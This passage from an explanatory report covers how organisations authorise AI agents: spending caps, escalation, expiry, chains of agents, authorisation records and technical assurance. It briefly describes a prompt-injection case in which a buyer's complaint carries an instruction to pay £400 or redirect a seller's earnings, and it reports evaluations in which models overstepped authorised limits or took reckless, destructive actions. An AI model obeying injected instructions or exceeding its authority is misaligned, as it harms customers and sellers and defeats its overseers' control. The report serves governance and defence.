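| Hold on a seller's payouts | Impose one for up to 24 hours | Fraud analyst | Head of fraud |
| Closure of a seller's account | Recommend it | Senior fraud analyst | Chief operating officer |

A team leader can approve a £400 refund, but the finance director must approve letting the agent pay refunds of up to £50, because that one approval covers every refund the agent pays. At perhaps 20,000 refunds a month, it commits up to £1 million a month.

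IMDA suggests as a rule of thumb that people should not be able to give an agent more permission than they have themselves. This is a sensible minimum, and it stops employees from using an agent to read files they may not open. It isn't enough for spending, though, because a team leader with a £500 limit could give an agent the same limit without breaking the rule.

The World Economic Forum wants both a deployment owner and an accountable risk owner to sign before an agent goes live. The deployment owner answers for the agent's results, and the risk owner approves the delegation and any later expansion. The deployment owner's budget will often benefit from the agent, so a second signature from someone outside the project has some value. The Forum also expects organisations to decide in advance who settles a disagreement between the risk owner and the person running the agent day to day. Canada's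 directive on automated decisions instead requires more senior approval for decisions with a greater likely impact.

### Why a limit per transaction is not enough

Limits on single transactions work fairly well for people because people are slow. A clerk who spends two minutes on each refund can handle 225 in a 7.5-hour day, so a limit of £50 per refund also caps the clerk's daily total at £11,250, even if no daily limit is written down. Under the same rule, an AI agent that pays one refund every ten seconds, day and night, could make 8,640 payments a day, worth up to £432,000.

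Suppose the marketplace normally pays 650 refunds a day, averaging £30, or £19,500 in total. It could cap the agent at £30,000 a day, which leaves room for busy days. A fault that made the agent refund far too much would then cost at most £30,000 before the agent stopped. But a milder fault could keep refunds just under the daily cap for weeks. Over 30 days the cap allows £900,000, which is £315,000 more than normal, so the marketplace also needs a monthly cap.

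| Limits in force | Most the agent could pay in 30 days |
|---|---|
| £50 per refund | £12,960,000 |
| £50 per refund and £30,000 a day | £900,000 |
| £50 per refund, £30,000 a day and £650,000 a month | £650,000 |

These caps also mean that the finance director is authorising up to £650,000 a month, a sum the company can check against the director's own limit. If the only limit were per refund, the monthly total would depend on how fast the software runs.

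A cap needs to cover every way money can leave. In Anthropic's shop, a cap on discounts alone would have missed the rise in refunds and store credits. Several copies of an agent running at once need to share one cap, because ten copies with a daily cap of £30,000 each could pay out £300,000 a day. The software should also set aside the amount of each payment before making it. Otherwise two copies could both read a balance of £40 and each pay out £30.

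The World Economic Forum also recommends spending caps and rate limits as a way to control the cost of running the agent. An agent stuck in a loop of planning and repeated tool calls can run up a large bill even if it issues no refunds.

Caps sometimes block legitimate payments. After a courier strike, for example, thousands of customers might be owed refunds on the same day. When the system reaches its cap, it should therefore refer the matter to a person who can raise the cap for that day and whose own limit covers the increase.

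### Escalation, expiry and withdrawal

An escalation trigger is a condition that sends a case from the system to a person, and the simplest is a money limit. IMDA also lists high-stakes and irreversible actions, and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may want to set their own triggers, since only some are happy for an agent to spend £200 without asking. IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, rather than long logs, and suggests that approvers could be required to give written reasons when an action is high-risk.

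A system also needs a default for when nobody answers a request for approval. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, argue that a system should decline to act whenever it can't verify that it is authorised, including during a network outage. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this is level 5 rather than level 6. This default is right for closing a seller's account, but it works less well when inaction also does harm, as when an agent has held a seller's payouts and needs approval to release them. Here the company can make the hold expire automatically after 24 hours, so that an unanswered request doesn't leave the seller without income. The World Economic Forum advises matching time limits for escalation to the agent's speed.

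Authority should also expire. Under IMDA's guidance, an agent's authority should normally last for a set time or a single session. Bucci and Lu add that it may end when a task is complete or a stated condition is met. An expiry date is useful even if nothing seems to have changed, because it forces someone to review the authority.

If an agent changes, its approval should be reviewed without waiting for the scheduled date. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body certifies the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. Giving the agent a new tool that can alter a database could invalidate it, and so could moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. The developer would then have to apply again, though minor changes might go through faster.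 A company can do something similar without an outside body by making its own approvals lapse under the same conditions.

Feng and colleagues propose testing an agent by running it first without help, then with increasing amounts of help until it completes enough of its tasks. A failure without help is hard to interpret, because the agent may have stopped to ask for approval, as designed, or it may be bad at the work. A company deciding how much supervision to require would need to know which.

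An agent can keep acting after its authority is withdrawn if a system checks that authority only at login. For example, if a manager withdraws an agent's authority at 2 p.m. but the payments system checked it only when the agent logged in that morning, the agent can carry on paying refunds until its session ends. Bucci and Lu therefore recommend checking authority each time the agent acts. Even then, a payment may already be under way when the withdrawal reaches the system, so they advise organisations to decide beforehand whether to let such actions finish and how to record them.

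Stopping an agent should require much less seniority than authorising it. If the night-shift supervisor wrongly pauses refunds, some customers wait until morning, whereas wrongly leaving the agent running could let it pay out bad refunds up to the rest of the day's cap. But the supervisor should not be able to restore or widen the agent's authority afterwards. The World Economic Forum advises companies that retire an agent to remove its credentials and tool access and reassign its tasks, since an unused login that still works gives access after the agent's authority has ended.

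### Chains of agents

Agents increasingly call on other agents. The World Economic Forum treats authorisation in these cases as "non-additive", meaning that the called agent may do only what both agents are permitted to do.

Suppose the marketplace has a customer-service agent that talks to buyers and a payments agent that moves money.

| Action | Customer-service agent | Payments agent | Payments agent when customer service calls it |
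|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay a refund | Up to £50 | Up to £500 | Up to £50 |
| Email a customer | Yes | No | No |
| Change a seller's bank details | No | Yes | No |

Only two of the four actions remain permitted, and the refund limit falls to the lower of the two figures. Adding a third agent to the chain could narrow these permissions further or leave them unchanged, but could never widen them.

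The rule protects against a familiar trick, in which a buyer might write a complaint containing an instruction to pay £400 or to send a seller's earnings to a new bank account. The customer-service agent might mistakenly pass the instruction on. A payments agent that checked only its own authority would then comply, because the request was within its limits. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, because the attacker uses a program that has more authority than they do.

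Read literally, though, the rule can block legitimate work. A company may deliberately deny its customer-service agent access to the payments database, so that agent has to call a payments agent to issue a refund. If the sets contained technical permissions, their intersection would exclude refunds, so they have to contain authority instead. The customer-service agent has the authority to cause a refund of up to £50, and the payments agent has the database access needed to carry it out. The Forum does not distinguish authority from technical permissions, so a company adopting its rule should be careful about what it puts in each set.

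Intersection doesn't enforce cumulative limits either. If an agent with a daily cap of £30,000 calls three others that each have the same cap, the intersection of its cap with each of theirs is £30,000, so the three together could pay £90,000. They have to share the calling agent's cap as a single budget.

The limits must also reach the agent at the end of the chain. Delegated authority is normally narrower than the authority it comes from, which Bucci and Lu call attenuation. They warn that systems often pass on only some of the conditions. If the customer-service agent sends "refund approved" without "up to £50, for undelivered parcels", the payments agent cannot apply the intersection. IMDA's recommendation that an agent's authority be non-transferable by default avoids some of this.

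The chain of authority should begin with a person, whose own permissions also limit what an agent may do for them. If an employee who isn't allowed to see salaries asks a personnel agent for a colleague's pay, the agent should refuse. IMDA allows an agent's identity to be tied to a supervising agent for accountability, but someone still has to be responsible for the supervising agent.

A chain of agents can produce a bad result even when each one stays within its limits. IMDA gives the example of a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks those above a threshold. The company would promise some customers refunds and then refuse to pay them. The problem is harder between companies, because a buyer's agent and a seller's agent may work under different approval rules. The World Economic Forum identifies this conflict but offers no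 general way to resolve it.

### Air Canada and the limits of an internal limit

Everything so far concerns authority inside an organisation. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the customer who relied on the airline's chatbot knew nothing of its internal arrangements. The law firm Lerners lists the five elements of negligent misrepresentation that the tribunal found: Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, its statement through the chatbot was untrue or misleading, it made the statement negligently, Moffatt relied on it, and this caused a loss. None of these elements depends on whether anyone at the airline had authorised the chatbot to discuss bereavement fares.

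The tribunal held Air Canada liable even though the correct policy was elsewhere on its website. According to Business Law Today, the airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that it had also linked to the page with the right policy. Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability* reports that the tribunal found Moffatt's reliance reasonable, since a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is more accurate than another. The damages were about three-quarters of the C$880 that Moffatt had claimed for the difference in fare, so the outcome for Air Canada was close to honouring the discount.

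Internal records might still have helped the airline on negligence if they had shown that someone regularly checked the chatbot's answers against the fare policy. They could also have hurt its case, for instance by showing that staff knew of the error and left the chatbot running.

### Robodebt and the power nobody had

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, by contrast, the government authorised more than it had the legal power to do. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the country's financial regulator, explains that the Department of Human Services developed the scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme relied heavily on income averaging, which estimates a person's fortnightly earnings by spreading their annual income evenly over the year.

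The method can show a debt that the person does not owe. For example, someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights with no income. Their annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Averaging makes it look as if they had A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits, although their claims were accurate.

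Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* explains that an annual average could not by itself establish that a person had been overpaid in a particular fortnight. The system also effectively shifted the burden of proof from Centrelink, the benefits agency, to recipients, who had to show that they did not owe the money.

The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reports that the Federal Court found income averaging unlawful that year. In 2020 the government settled a class action and decided to reduce every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in the final report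 of July 2023.

Robodebt was a government programme with senior backing, but nobody in the department or the cabinet had the power to treat averaged income as sufficient proof of a debt, so more signatures would have made no difference. Only Parliament could have granted that power, by changing the law. The intersection rule for chains of agents applies here too, because an organisation's legal powers are the first set in the chain and no later approval can add an action missing from that set.

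A better position on either scale would not have fixed the defect either, because the method of proving overpayments was unlawful, even though recovering them was a lawful aim. An official who reviewed every averaged debt before it went out would still have been approving unlawful debts. For decisions that affect people's rights, the approval schedule therefore needs an earlier step, in which a lawyer identifies the legal power the organisation is relying on and confirms that it covers the method as well as the aim.

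## What a complete authorisation record contains

The fullest published design for an authorisation record is probably the World Economic Forum's Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, which the Forum developed with the consultancy Capgemini and released in May 2026. A company writes a separate profile for each workflow, so the same agent can have broad authority in one and very little in another. If several agents work together on a task, one profile covers them all.

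### The seven sections of the profile

The profile has seven sections, each with a test for when it is complete. Sections D, E and F each have an early test and a later one, because the company has to plan its controls, trials and monitoring before it can run them.

| Section | What it records | When it is complete |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | The agent's purpose and the tasks outside it | The company has approved the purpose, boundaries and escalation triggers, and named a deployment owner |
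| B. Operating context | The workflow, users, systems, types of data and jurisdictions | The deployment owner accepts the description |
| C. Authority and consequential events | What the agent may do, may do on conditions, and may never do | Every consequential event has a checkpoint and an approver, and the record states what would justify wider authority |
| D. Controls and enforcement | How software enforces the limits in C | *Design:* every limit has a technical control. *Release:* nobody can bypass the controls in normal operation, and staff have tested pausing the agent and shutting it down |
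| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | The test results the agent needs before release and before any increase in authority | *Design:* the company has assigned and justified a risk tier. *Release:* the version going live has met that tier's thresholds |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | What the agent does in use, what goes wrong and what changes | *Release:* alerts work and staff have rehearsed escalation. *In use:* staff can reconstruct any consequential event from start to finish |
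| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | Who approved the agent, and when they will review it | The required approvals are on file, with a review schedule and a list of events that trigger an earlier review |

An agent passes through three gates. At the first, the deployment owner and the risk owner approve the draft of sections A to E. Engineers then build the controls and test the agent in a sandbox, a copy of the working environment where it cannot do anything irreversible. At the second gate, the same two people approve live operation, along with security or compliance staff if the risk tier requires them. The third gate applies for as long as the agent runs, and requires the company to hold its reviews on schedule and re-authorise the agent whenever its scope, authority, context or risk tier changes.

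Under Section D, a company may not rely solely on AI oversight to protect a critical boundary. This would have ruled out the arrangement in Anthropic's shop, where one AI agent approved another's refunds. The same section requires consequential events to be reversible. Taken literally, that requirement would exclude any agent that emails customers. Elsewhere the Forum asks for reversibility only where possible, with stricter limits on irreversible actions, which is much more workable.

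The profile has no separate entry for the legal power behind a decision, a power that Australia's Robodebt scheme lacked. A public body would need to add this entry, most naturally to Section B, alongside the jurisdictions.

### The register of consequential events

Section C includes a register of consequential events, which the Forum defines as outputs with a significant impact, whether legal, financial, reputational or of some other kind. For each one, the company records the action, the reason it is consequential, whether anyone can reverse it, the checkpoint, the approver and the escalation path. For an agent that answers customers' questions about their bills, some entries might be:

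| Action | Reason | Reversible? | Checkpoint | Approver | Escalation path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a standard message about an invoice's status | The customer may rely on it | No, though the company can send a correction | Software compares the message with the ledger | Head of billing | Billing clerk |
| Change the code that routes a case to a team | A wrong code delays a complaint | Yes | Software accepts only codes on a fixed list | Head of billing | Team leader |
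| Reply to a customer who disputes an invoice | The reply may concede or assert a debt | No | A clerk reads and edits the draft | Billing clerk | Team leader |

The definition also covers interactions with customers, so every message this agent sends is a consequential event. The register stays short because it has one row for each type of action, which is much like a decision class.

In the first two rows, the checkpoint is software. The Forum allows this because people cannot check every action at scale, but it still wants an approver for every event. The sensible reading is that whoever approved the rule behind an automatic check counts as its approver. On this reading, the head of billing has approved every message the rule lets through.

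### Holmström's delegation contract

Holmström's delegation contract, a template of about two pages, covers much of the same content. Its six dimensions are the boundaries of the task, the agent's authority and technical permissions, the evidence the agent needs before acting, the triggers for escalation, the agent's tier of autonomy, and "recertification" (Holmström's word for re-authorisation).

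The two designs use "evidence" differently. In the Forum's profile it mostly means pre-release test results, whereas in the contract it means what the agent must have for each case. Andon Labs' AI-run café shows why evidence for each case is useful. Duet (2026), in *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, reports that the café's lead agent, Mona, ordered large quantities of supplies that didn't match the menu it had designed. Duet, who works at the Forum, attributes failures like this to unclear boundaries and loosely defined objectives. A spending limit would have capped the cost, but the orders could easily have been within it. A rule that every order must match a dish on the current menu would have caught them.

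The contract has three tiers of autonomy. At Tier 1, Advisory, the agent drafts and recommends, and a person acts. At Tier 2, Conditional Automation, it carries out narrowly defined actions if the case passes a set of checks. At Tier 3, Delegated Execution, it completes a whole class of routine cases without prior approval, subject to limits and monitoring.

Tiers 2 and 3 are hard to tell apart because, in Holmström's billing example, nobody reads the message before it goes out at either tier. In practice, they differ because a Tier 3 agent also closes the case afterwards, so a clerk has less reason to look at it again. The contract also lacks a tier for an agent that prepares an action and carries it out once a person approves, a common arrangement (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale).

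The business owner and the manager accountable for the arrangement both sign the contract at every tier. Tiers 2 and 3 also need a technical reviewer and a reviewer from risk, legal, compliance or security. Moving up a tier requires a new authorisation, and a senior business owner must approve the tier before the agent can change records or write to outsiders.

### A record for a billing-support agent

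The table below shows a completed record for the billing agent at Tier 2. The entries on actions, evidence, triggers, suspension and reopening come from Holmström, while the numerical limits, job titles and review date are invented.

| Entry | Billing-support agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answer routine questions about the status of invoices |
| May do | Send a standard invoice-status message; update a case's routing code |
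| May never do | Waive a fee; change payment terms; close a hardship complaint; make legal statements on the company's behalf |
| Evidence needed first | The invoice, the account's status, an approved help article, a match in the ledger, and the current version of the data source |
| Must stop if | A ledger match is missing; records conflict; the customer mentions hardship or has complained before; there are signs of fraud; policies conflict; confidence is low |
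| Limits | Consumer accounts only; invoices up to £500; 400 messages a day |
| Owner | Billing operations manager |
| Approvers | Billing operations manager, head of customer service, lead engineer, compliance officer |
| Who may suspend it | Billing operations manager or compliance officer |
| What reopens the record | A new model or prompt; a change in billing policy, data sources or integrations; an incident; a shift in how often staff overrule the agent |
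| Next review | In six months |

Suppose a customer emails to ask whether last week's payment has arrived, and adds that they have lost their job and cannot afford another late fee. The agent could answer the payment question, but the whole case goes to a clerk because the customer mentioned hardship. The request for leniency needs different authority from the payment question, although both are in the same email.

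Technical permissions can enforce only some of the prohibitions. An agent without write access to charges cannot waive a fee, but it could still tell a customer that the fee had been waived, a mistake similar to the one Air Canada's chatbot made. The safest remedy is to let the agent send only approved wording, with blanks for the invoice number, date and status. This also prevents it from making legal statements.

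The triggers vary in reliability. Software can compare a message with the ledger or count a customer's previous complaints, but recognising hardship takes interpretation, since few customers use the word. Low confidence is probably the weakest trigger, because an agent can be confident and wrong, which is one of the main risks the contract should address.

"A shift in how often staff overrule the agent" needs a number before anyone can act on it. Suppose clerks check 200 messages a month and normally correct four of them, or 2%. If the agent's error rate hadn't changed, ten or more corrections would occur by chance in fewer than one month in a hundred, so ten would be a reasonable threshold for reopening the record.

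Holmström gives the power to suspend the agent to the workflow owner or a risk or compliance reviewer. If the agent answers customers overnight, the company should also give it to the night-shift supervisor.

### One row per workflow

A much simpler design for security teams gives each workflow one row in a table. The five columns record how independently the agent may act, who answers for it, where a person approves or reverses its actions, what harm remains possible, and when the approval expires or needs review. A team can start with the two or three workflows in which an agent already does something costly or hard to reverse.

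The autonomy column sets a separate level for reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. An agent that cleans up firewall rules might read them freely and disable any that have been unused for 90 days, but need an engineer's approval to permanently delete one.

An action counts as a deletion if the agent cannot undo it in the same system with the authority it already has. Restoring a saved copy does not count as undoing, so purging an email is a deletion even if the company keeps the message in quarantine. Canada's questionnaire instead gives credit for safeguards. The stricter rule seems better for a record of authority, because a quarantine can fail and the agent has the power to delete even when it works.

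When a row expires, anything the agent used to do alone needs a person's approval until the owner renews the row. Holmström's template has a space for the next review date but no rule for what happens if the review is missed, and a company using the template would do well to add this rule.

This format is brief but loses detail. Under it, the billing agent could read accounts on its own, write only routing codes, send only standard invoice-status messages, and never spend or delete. Fee waivers don't fit any of the five kinds of action well, because the company gives up money without spending it. The evidence required for each message would have to go in the autonomy column as a condition or in another document.

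### A design built around change

*Governing Delegated Authority in Agentic AI* (Buiting, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Groningen, proposes a Delegation Governance Architecture that focuses more on what happens after approval. The company sets an outer boundary on what it could delegate, decides how much to delegate within that boundary, specifies how to monitor the agent, and revises all three as circumstances change. A versioned file, the Delegation Decision Artefact, records each decision with its reasons and evidence. The architecture only prepares the decision, and the company's existing approval process still has to grant the authority.

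For the billing agent, the outer boundary might include payment reminders even though the agent's current authority covers only invoice-status messages. If the company later wanted the agent to send reminders, it could consider that change without reconsidering fee waivers.

Buiting separates changes that extend an agent's authority from those that don't. Connecting the billing agent to the system for payment plans would extend its authority, but rewording its greeting would not. Under Holmström's triggers, both changes would reopen the record, because the greeting is part of the prompt. Buiting's approach avoids many reviews, but somebody has to judge every change, and a small edit to a prompt can affect an agent's behaviour unexpectedly.

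The architecture also allows an agent to make decisions only if the company can monitor them. If the billing system did not log which help article the agent had used, the company could not check whether the agent was following the evidence rule. It would then have to improve the logs or narrow the agent's authority, perhaps to drafting.

### What has been tested

None of the four designs comes with data on outcomes. The Forum drew on working-group meetings, workshops and interviews, and calls its profile an "early contribution". It lists faster deployment and lower operational risk among the intended results but gives no figures for either. Holmström's article is conceptual and uses the billing agent as an illustration. It builds on a field experiment in which GPT-4 made management consultants faster and better at some tasks and less accurate at another. That result supports the view that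 success at one task is weak evidence of success at another, at least for models of that generation, but the experiment did not involve delegation contracts. The sample rows in the table for security teams contain invented values.

Buiting's thesis reports an evaluation, though not in live use. The research took place at CGI, an IT consultancy, mainly in its Dutch business. Thirteen practitioners took part in eleven interview sessions. These interviews informed the design, so they cannot also show that it works. The separate evaluation had three parts.

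In the first part, Buiting applied the idea of delegated authority, but not the whole architecture, to another researcher's proposal for four agents that would help CGI manage documentation. After seeing an early overview of Buiting's work, that researcher added controls for deployment, rollback and review. Buiting then added an explicit boundary for each agent, a classification of its actions and triggers for review. This shows that applying the approach raises questions a designer may have missed. It was not an independent test, because the two researchers influenced each other's work, and the agents were not yet in operation.

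For the second part, six senior consultants in Groningen answered a questionnaire, and three took part in a discussion. On a five-point scale, the questionnaire respondents averaged 4.8 for their familiarity with AI agents, but 2.7 for the readiness of CGI's processes to govern them and 2.8 for clarity about who is accountable if an agent makes an unapproved decision. One participant said such a framework "should have been created three years ago". The questions were about CGI's situation, so the scores suggest that these consultants see a need for such a framework but do not measure the quality of the architecture. Time was short, so the discussion covered an abbreviated version of the full model.

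The third part is the most useful for other companies. Buiting listed nine functions that an organisation must perform around the architecture and looked for each at CGI. Six existed in part. The three closest to the agent were absent. Nobody had the job of turning a proposal into limits on the agent's authority, monitoring whether it stayed within them, or approving that authority as a separate decision. CGI already had AI councils, a risk matrix and a responsible-AI framework, so less prepared companies may well have the same gaps. The other designs also depend on people to do these jobs. If a company adopts a template without assigning them, nobody will be responsible for using it.

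Buiting acknowledges that there is no evidence yet on whether the benefits justify the extra work. Similar designs continue to appear, including *AI-GRACE* (2026), which proposes an "Agent Operating Envelope" that specifies permitted and prohibited actions, limits, duration and conditions for withdrawal. It also warns that requesting an envelope does not establish authorisation, which a team might forget after completing the form.

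### The charge of bureaucracy

Critics of AI governance worry that it produces delay and paperwork without improving safety. Stanford Law School's *A Paralysis Prescription* (2026) argues that a company with many AI committees spreads accountability so widely that nobody has the authority or incentive to say yes. If three committees must approve a project in turn and each meets quarterly, the project could wait up to nine months.

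Research on responsible-AI paperwork gives the critics some support. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) found that data scientists largely ignored assessment templates, even with active coaching from a governance team, and did the minimum when their managers asked. When the researchers asked one data scientist about possible concerns with a project, the data scientist immediately said there were none. In the workshop described in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), a team preparing to comply with the EU's AI Act regarded technical documentation as a burden, especially keeping it up to date. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of studies, also reports that documents are hard to keep up to date when models change quickly, and that there is confusion about who owns them.

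According to the review, missing documentation often prevented teams from passing on what they knew and frustrated the people who needed it. Some companies have made documentation part of employees' performance targets, which motivated staff to keep writing it.

An authorisation record should be harder to ignore than an ethics questionnaire if the agent's access depends on it. The Forum wants profiles to become machine-readable so that software can enforce them. An engineer who wanted the billing agent to send messages would first have to change the record. People could still fill it in carelessly, but the agent's permissions would at least match what they had written. Holmström's contract addresses the committee problem by requiring two to four named signatories rather than a series of meetings, though one slow signatory can still delay approval.

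Holmström also replies that many uses of AI don't need a contract, so it is not "a universal paperwork burden". An employee who asks a chatbot for ideas or help with a memo doesn't need one, as long as they substantially review the result and no authority passes to the system. Regular use in a business process such as claims handling or procurement requires one. For safety-critical control, regulated decisions and irreversible financial or legal actions, the company needs further testing and formal controls as well as the contract.

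The test is whether the AI's output can become an action of the organisation "without substantial human rework". The answer can depend on how staff behave, as it did with SCHUFA's credit scores. Billing clerks who rewrite most of an agent's drafts are still making the decisions, but if they send 95% of the drafts unchanged, the agent is in effect writing to customers, whatever its official tier. A company can check this by comparing the drafts with the messages that clerks sent.

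Employees also build agents for themselves, and if every experiment required a full record, they would probably build them in secret. The Forum would leave such prototypes alone until they connect to company systems, spread across teams or start to do something consequential. It also advises companies to write down an agent's expected benefit before they commit to it, so that they can weigh that benefit against the burden of governing the agent. For some small uses, the agent will save less time than its record would take to maintain, and the company can then limit the agent to drafting or do without it.

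## How an authorisation record differs from technical assurance

The billing agent's authorisation record defines which messages the agent may send. It does not show whether the agent will quote the right invoice or stop when a customer mentions hardship. Engineers answer those questions with technical assurance, meaning tests, monitoring and argument that give grounds for confidence in how a system behaves. A company often receives much of this assurance from the developer before it has decided anything about the system's authority, so it can easily mistake good test results for permission.

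### What the technical documents can show

An evaluation is a test of an AI system on a set of tasks under stated conditions. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model it released in September 2026, includes one that bears directly on authority. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks and measured how often they went beyond the target it had authorised. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time when run without the commercial product's safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. This is evidence that Astra stays within scope better than Sol on such tasks, but it is weak evidence about whether a billing agent built on Astra would promise a customer a fee waiver.

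Developers publish such results in several kinds of document, which the World Economic Forum distinguishes by what they describe. A model card covers a model's characteristics, training data, test results and known limitations. A system card covers the larger application that contains the model, including its risks and the measures against them. An agent card adds the agent's tools, memory, interfaces and intended behaviour.

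In practice, these labels are imprecise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safeguards and monitoring around the model, but OpenAI ran many of its safety tests on the model alone, with the system-level safeguards switched off. A deployer therefore has to check what the developer tested before relying on a score.

*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) criticises model cards for describing only one model at one time. Its example is BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot that combined several models. The chatbot's classifier for hostile users depended on user feedback and a separate set of safety classifiers, so a card for each component would not have explained a failure of the whole system. A refund agent that combines a language model, a fraud filter and a payment tool has the same problem.

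An assurance case joins the evidence about a system into one argument. A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim is about safety. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out a process for the US Department of Defense in which the top-level claim for every system is that it achieves what its users want, introduces no unacceptable risks, and continues to do both for its whole life "while operating within its defined scope". Developers break this claim into smaller ones, attach evidence to each, and submit the argument to the system's stakeholders, who accept it or send it back.

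For the billing agent, one smaller claim might be that it quotes the correct invoice, supported by a test on 2,000 old tickets. Another might be that nobody can bypass its cap of 400 messages a day. Putting the claims side by side helps expose gaps between what different specialists check. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot whose security testers look only for familiar software flaws while a safety board checks the mechanical parts. Both groups are satisfied, and neither notices that someone could make the robot move dangerously by feeding it misleading sensor data.

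| Document | What a deployer can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | How one version did on certain tasks | How it will do on different tasks |
| Model card | The model's training, results and known limits | How the model behaves alongside other software |
| System card | The risks the developer found, and its safeguards | What the deployer has connected the system to |
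| Agent card | Which tools the agent can use | Which of them this company lets it use, and for what |
| Assurance case | Why the evidence as a whole supports a claim | Whether anyone has authorised the scope that the claim assumes |

### Why an organisation needs both

The case for keeping authorisation separate from assurance has three premises:

1. Evidence that a system can do a task does not settle whether it may.
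2. Permission to do a task does not show that the system will stay within its limits.
3. An organisation should let a system act on its behalf only if someone has decided that it may and there are good grounds to expect it to stay within its limits.

It follows that the organisation needs an authorisation record and technical assurance, and cannot substitute one for the other.

Robodebt illustrates the first premise. Its software could have averaged every income without an arithmetical error, and the scheme would still have been unlawful. The premise also holds where the law sets no rule. An agent might grant fee waivers more consistently than clerks do, and a company could still reserve those decisions for staff because each waiver gives up revenue. Holmström distinguishes capability, whether a system can produce something useful, from authority, whether the organisation is prepared to let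 that output change anything.

An accepted assurance case overlaps with an authorisation record and could be read as a permission in itself. In Kapusta and colleagues' framework, a system counts as assured only when the relevant people have accepted that its risks are tolerable, and accepting a risk on an organisation's behalf is an exercise of authority. The same manager may well sign both records. But the case's top-level claim holds only within a "defined scope", which the framework takes as its starting point, and each programme must decide who accepts the case and how much risk is acceptable. Someone still needs the authority to make those choices.

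The second premise is well supported. The 48% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol counts cases in which a model went past a limit. Anthropic reported in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal workings indicate it is aware the actions are transgressive. A clearer instruction would not help much if the model already recognises that it is going past a limit.

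The third premise is a judgement about how organisations ought to run, and it is weakest for trivial uses. An office manager can reasonably let an agent reorder printer paper without an assurance case. For anything that could do real harm, an organisation needs both an authorisation record and technical assurance, because otherwise it would be acting without a decision or without evidence.

Each record also depends on information from the other. OpenAI could measure how often its models overstepped only because it had first specified an authorised target. A company cannot test whether an agent exceeds its authority until someone has set that authority. To set a sensible refund limit, the company also needs to know roughly how often the agent gets refunds wrong.

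### Holmström's matrix

Holmström combines the two considerations in a matrix. One axis is whether the agent has performed reliably in the particular workflow, and the other is whether the company has specified the agent's authority, limits and owner. The entries below place the billing agent in each cell.

| | Authority not specified | Authority specified |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable in this workflow** | *Unsafe scaling risk:* the agent does well on invoice questions, but nobody has specified when it may send a reply | *Authorise and monitor:* the agent sends routine replies within its limits, and staff watch the results |
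| **Not shown to be reliable** | *Exploratory use:* the agent only drafts, and staff decide what to send | *Governed pilot:* the terms are clear, but the company is still testing the agent or keeps human approval |

Holmström considers the top-left cell the most hazardous. When an agent does well, people are tempted to give it more work before anyone has written down what it may do. An agent in the bottom-left cell has neither good results nor clear limits, but Holmström would keep it away from live operations, and its poor or unknown performance gives managers little reason to extend its use.

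An agent can move to a different cell of the matrix even when its authorisation record stays the same. If the developer replaces the billing agent's underlying model, the old test results describe a different system, and the agent drops from "authorise and monitor" to the pilot cell until someone repeats the tests. Holmström recommends consulting the matrix before deployment, before any increase in autonomy and after a material change.

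The matrix has no cell for a use that the company has refused to authorise. Its horizontal axis measures how fully the company has specified the agent's authority, and a ban on waiving fees can be fully specified. If tests then showed that the agent decided waivers well, a literal reading of the matrix would put that use under "authorise and monitor". A company using the matrix should therefore treat the right-hand column as meaning that the record permits the action.

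### Limits enforced in code

Suppose the marketplace's payments system rejects any refund above £50 that its agent attempts, a kind of limit the World Economic Forum calls policy-as-code. The agent then cannot exceed its limit, so a critic might argue that there is no longer a difference between what it may do and what it will do.

The critic is mostly right about that one limit. The company no longer has to predict how a language model will behave, and it can test a short piece of payment code far more thoroughly than it can test the model. This is a good reason to enforce limits in software wherever possible.

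However, the code cannot show that £50 was the approved figure. If an engineer types 500 by mistake, the software will enforce £500 just as reliably, and the company will find the error only by comparing the setting with what the finance director approved. Someone also has to test that the agent has no other way to access the money.

Many limits are hard to express in code. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) examines AI that helps security analysts search a company's logs for signs of an attack. The AI drafts queries in Microsoft's Kusto Query Language, whose ordinary queries can read data but not change it. Even with read-only access, a query without a time limit can scan enormous amounts of data and run up a large bill, and a badly chosen one can expose sensitive fields or mislead the analyst. The logs may also contain text that an attacker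 planted to influence the AI. Software can enforce a time limit, but a person still has to decide whether searching an employee's email is justified.

### False comfort from a signature

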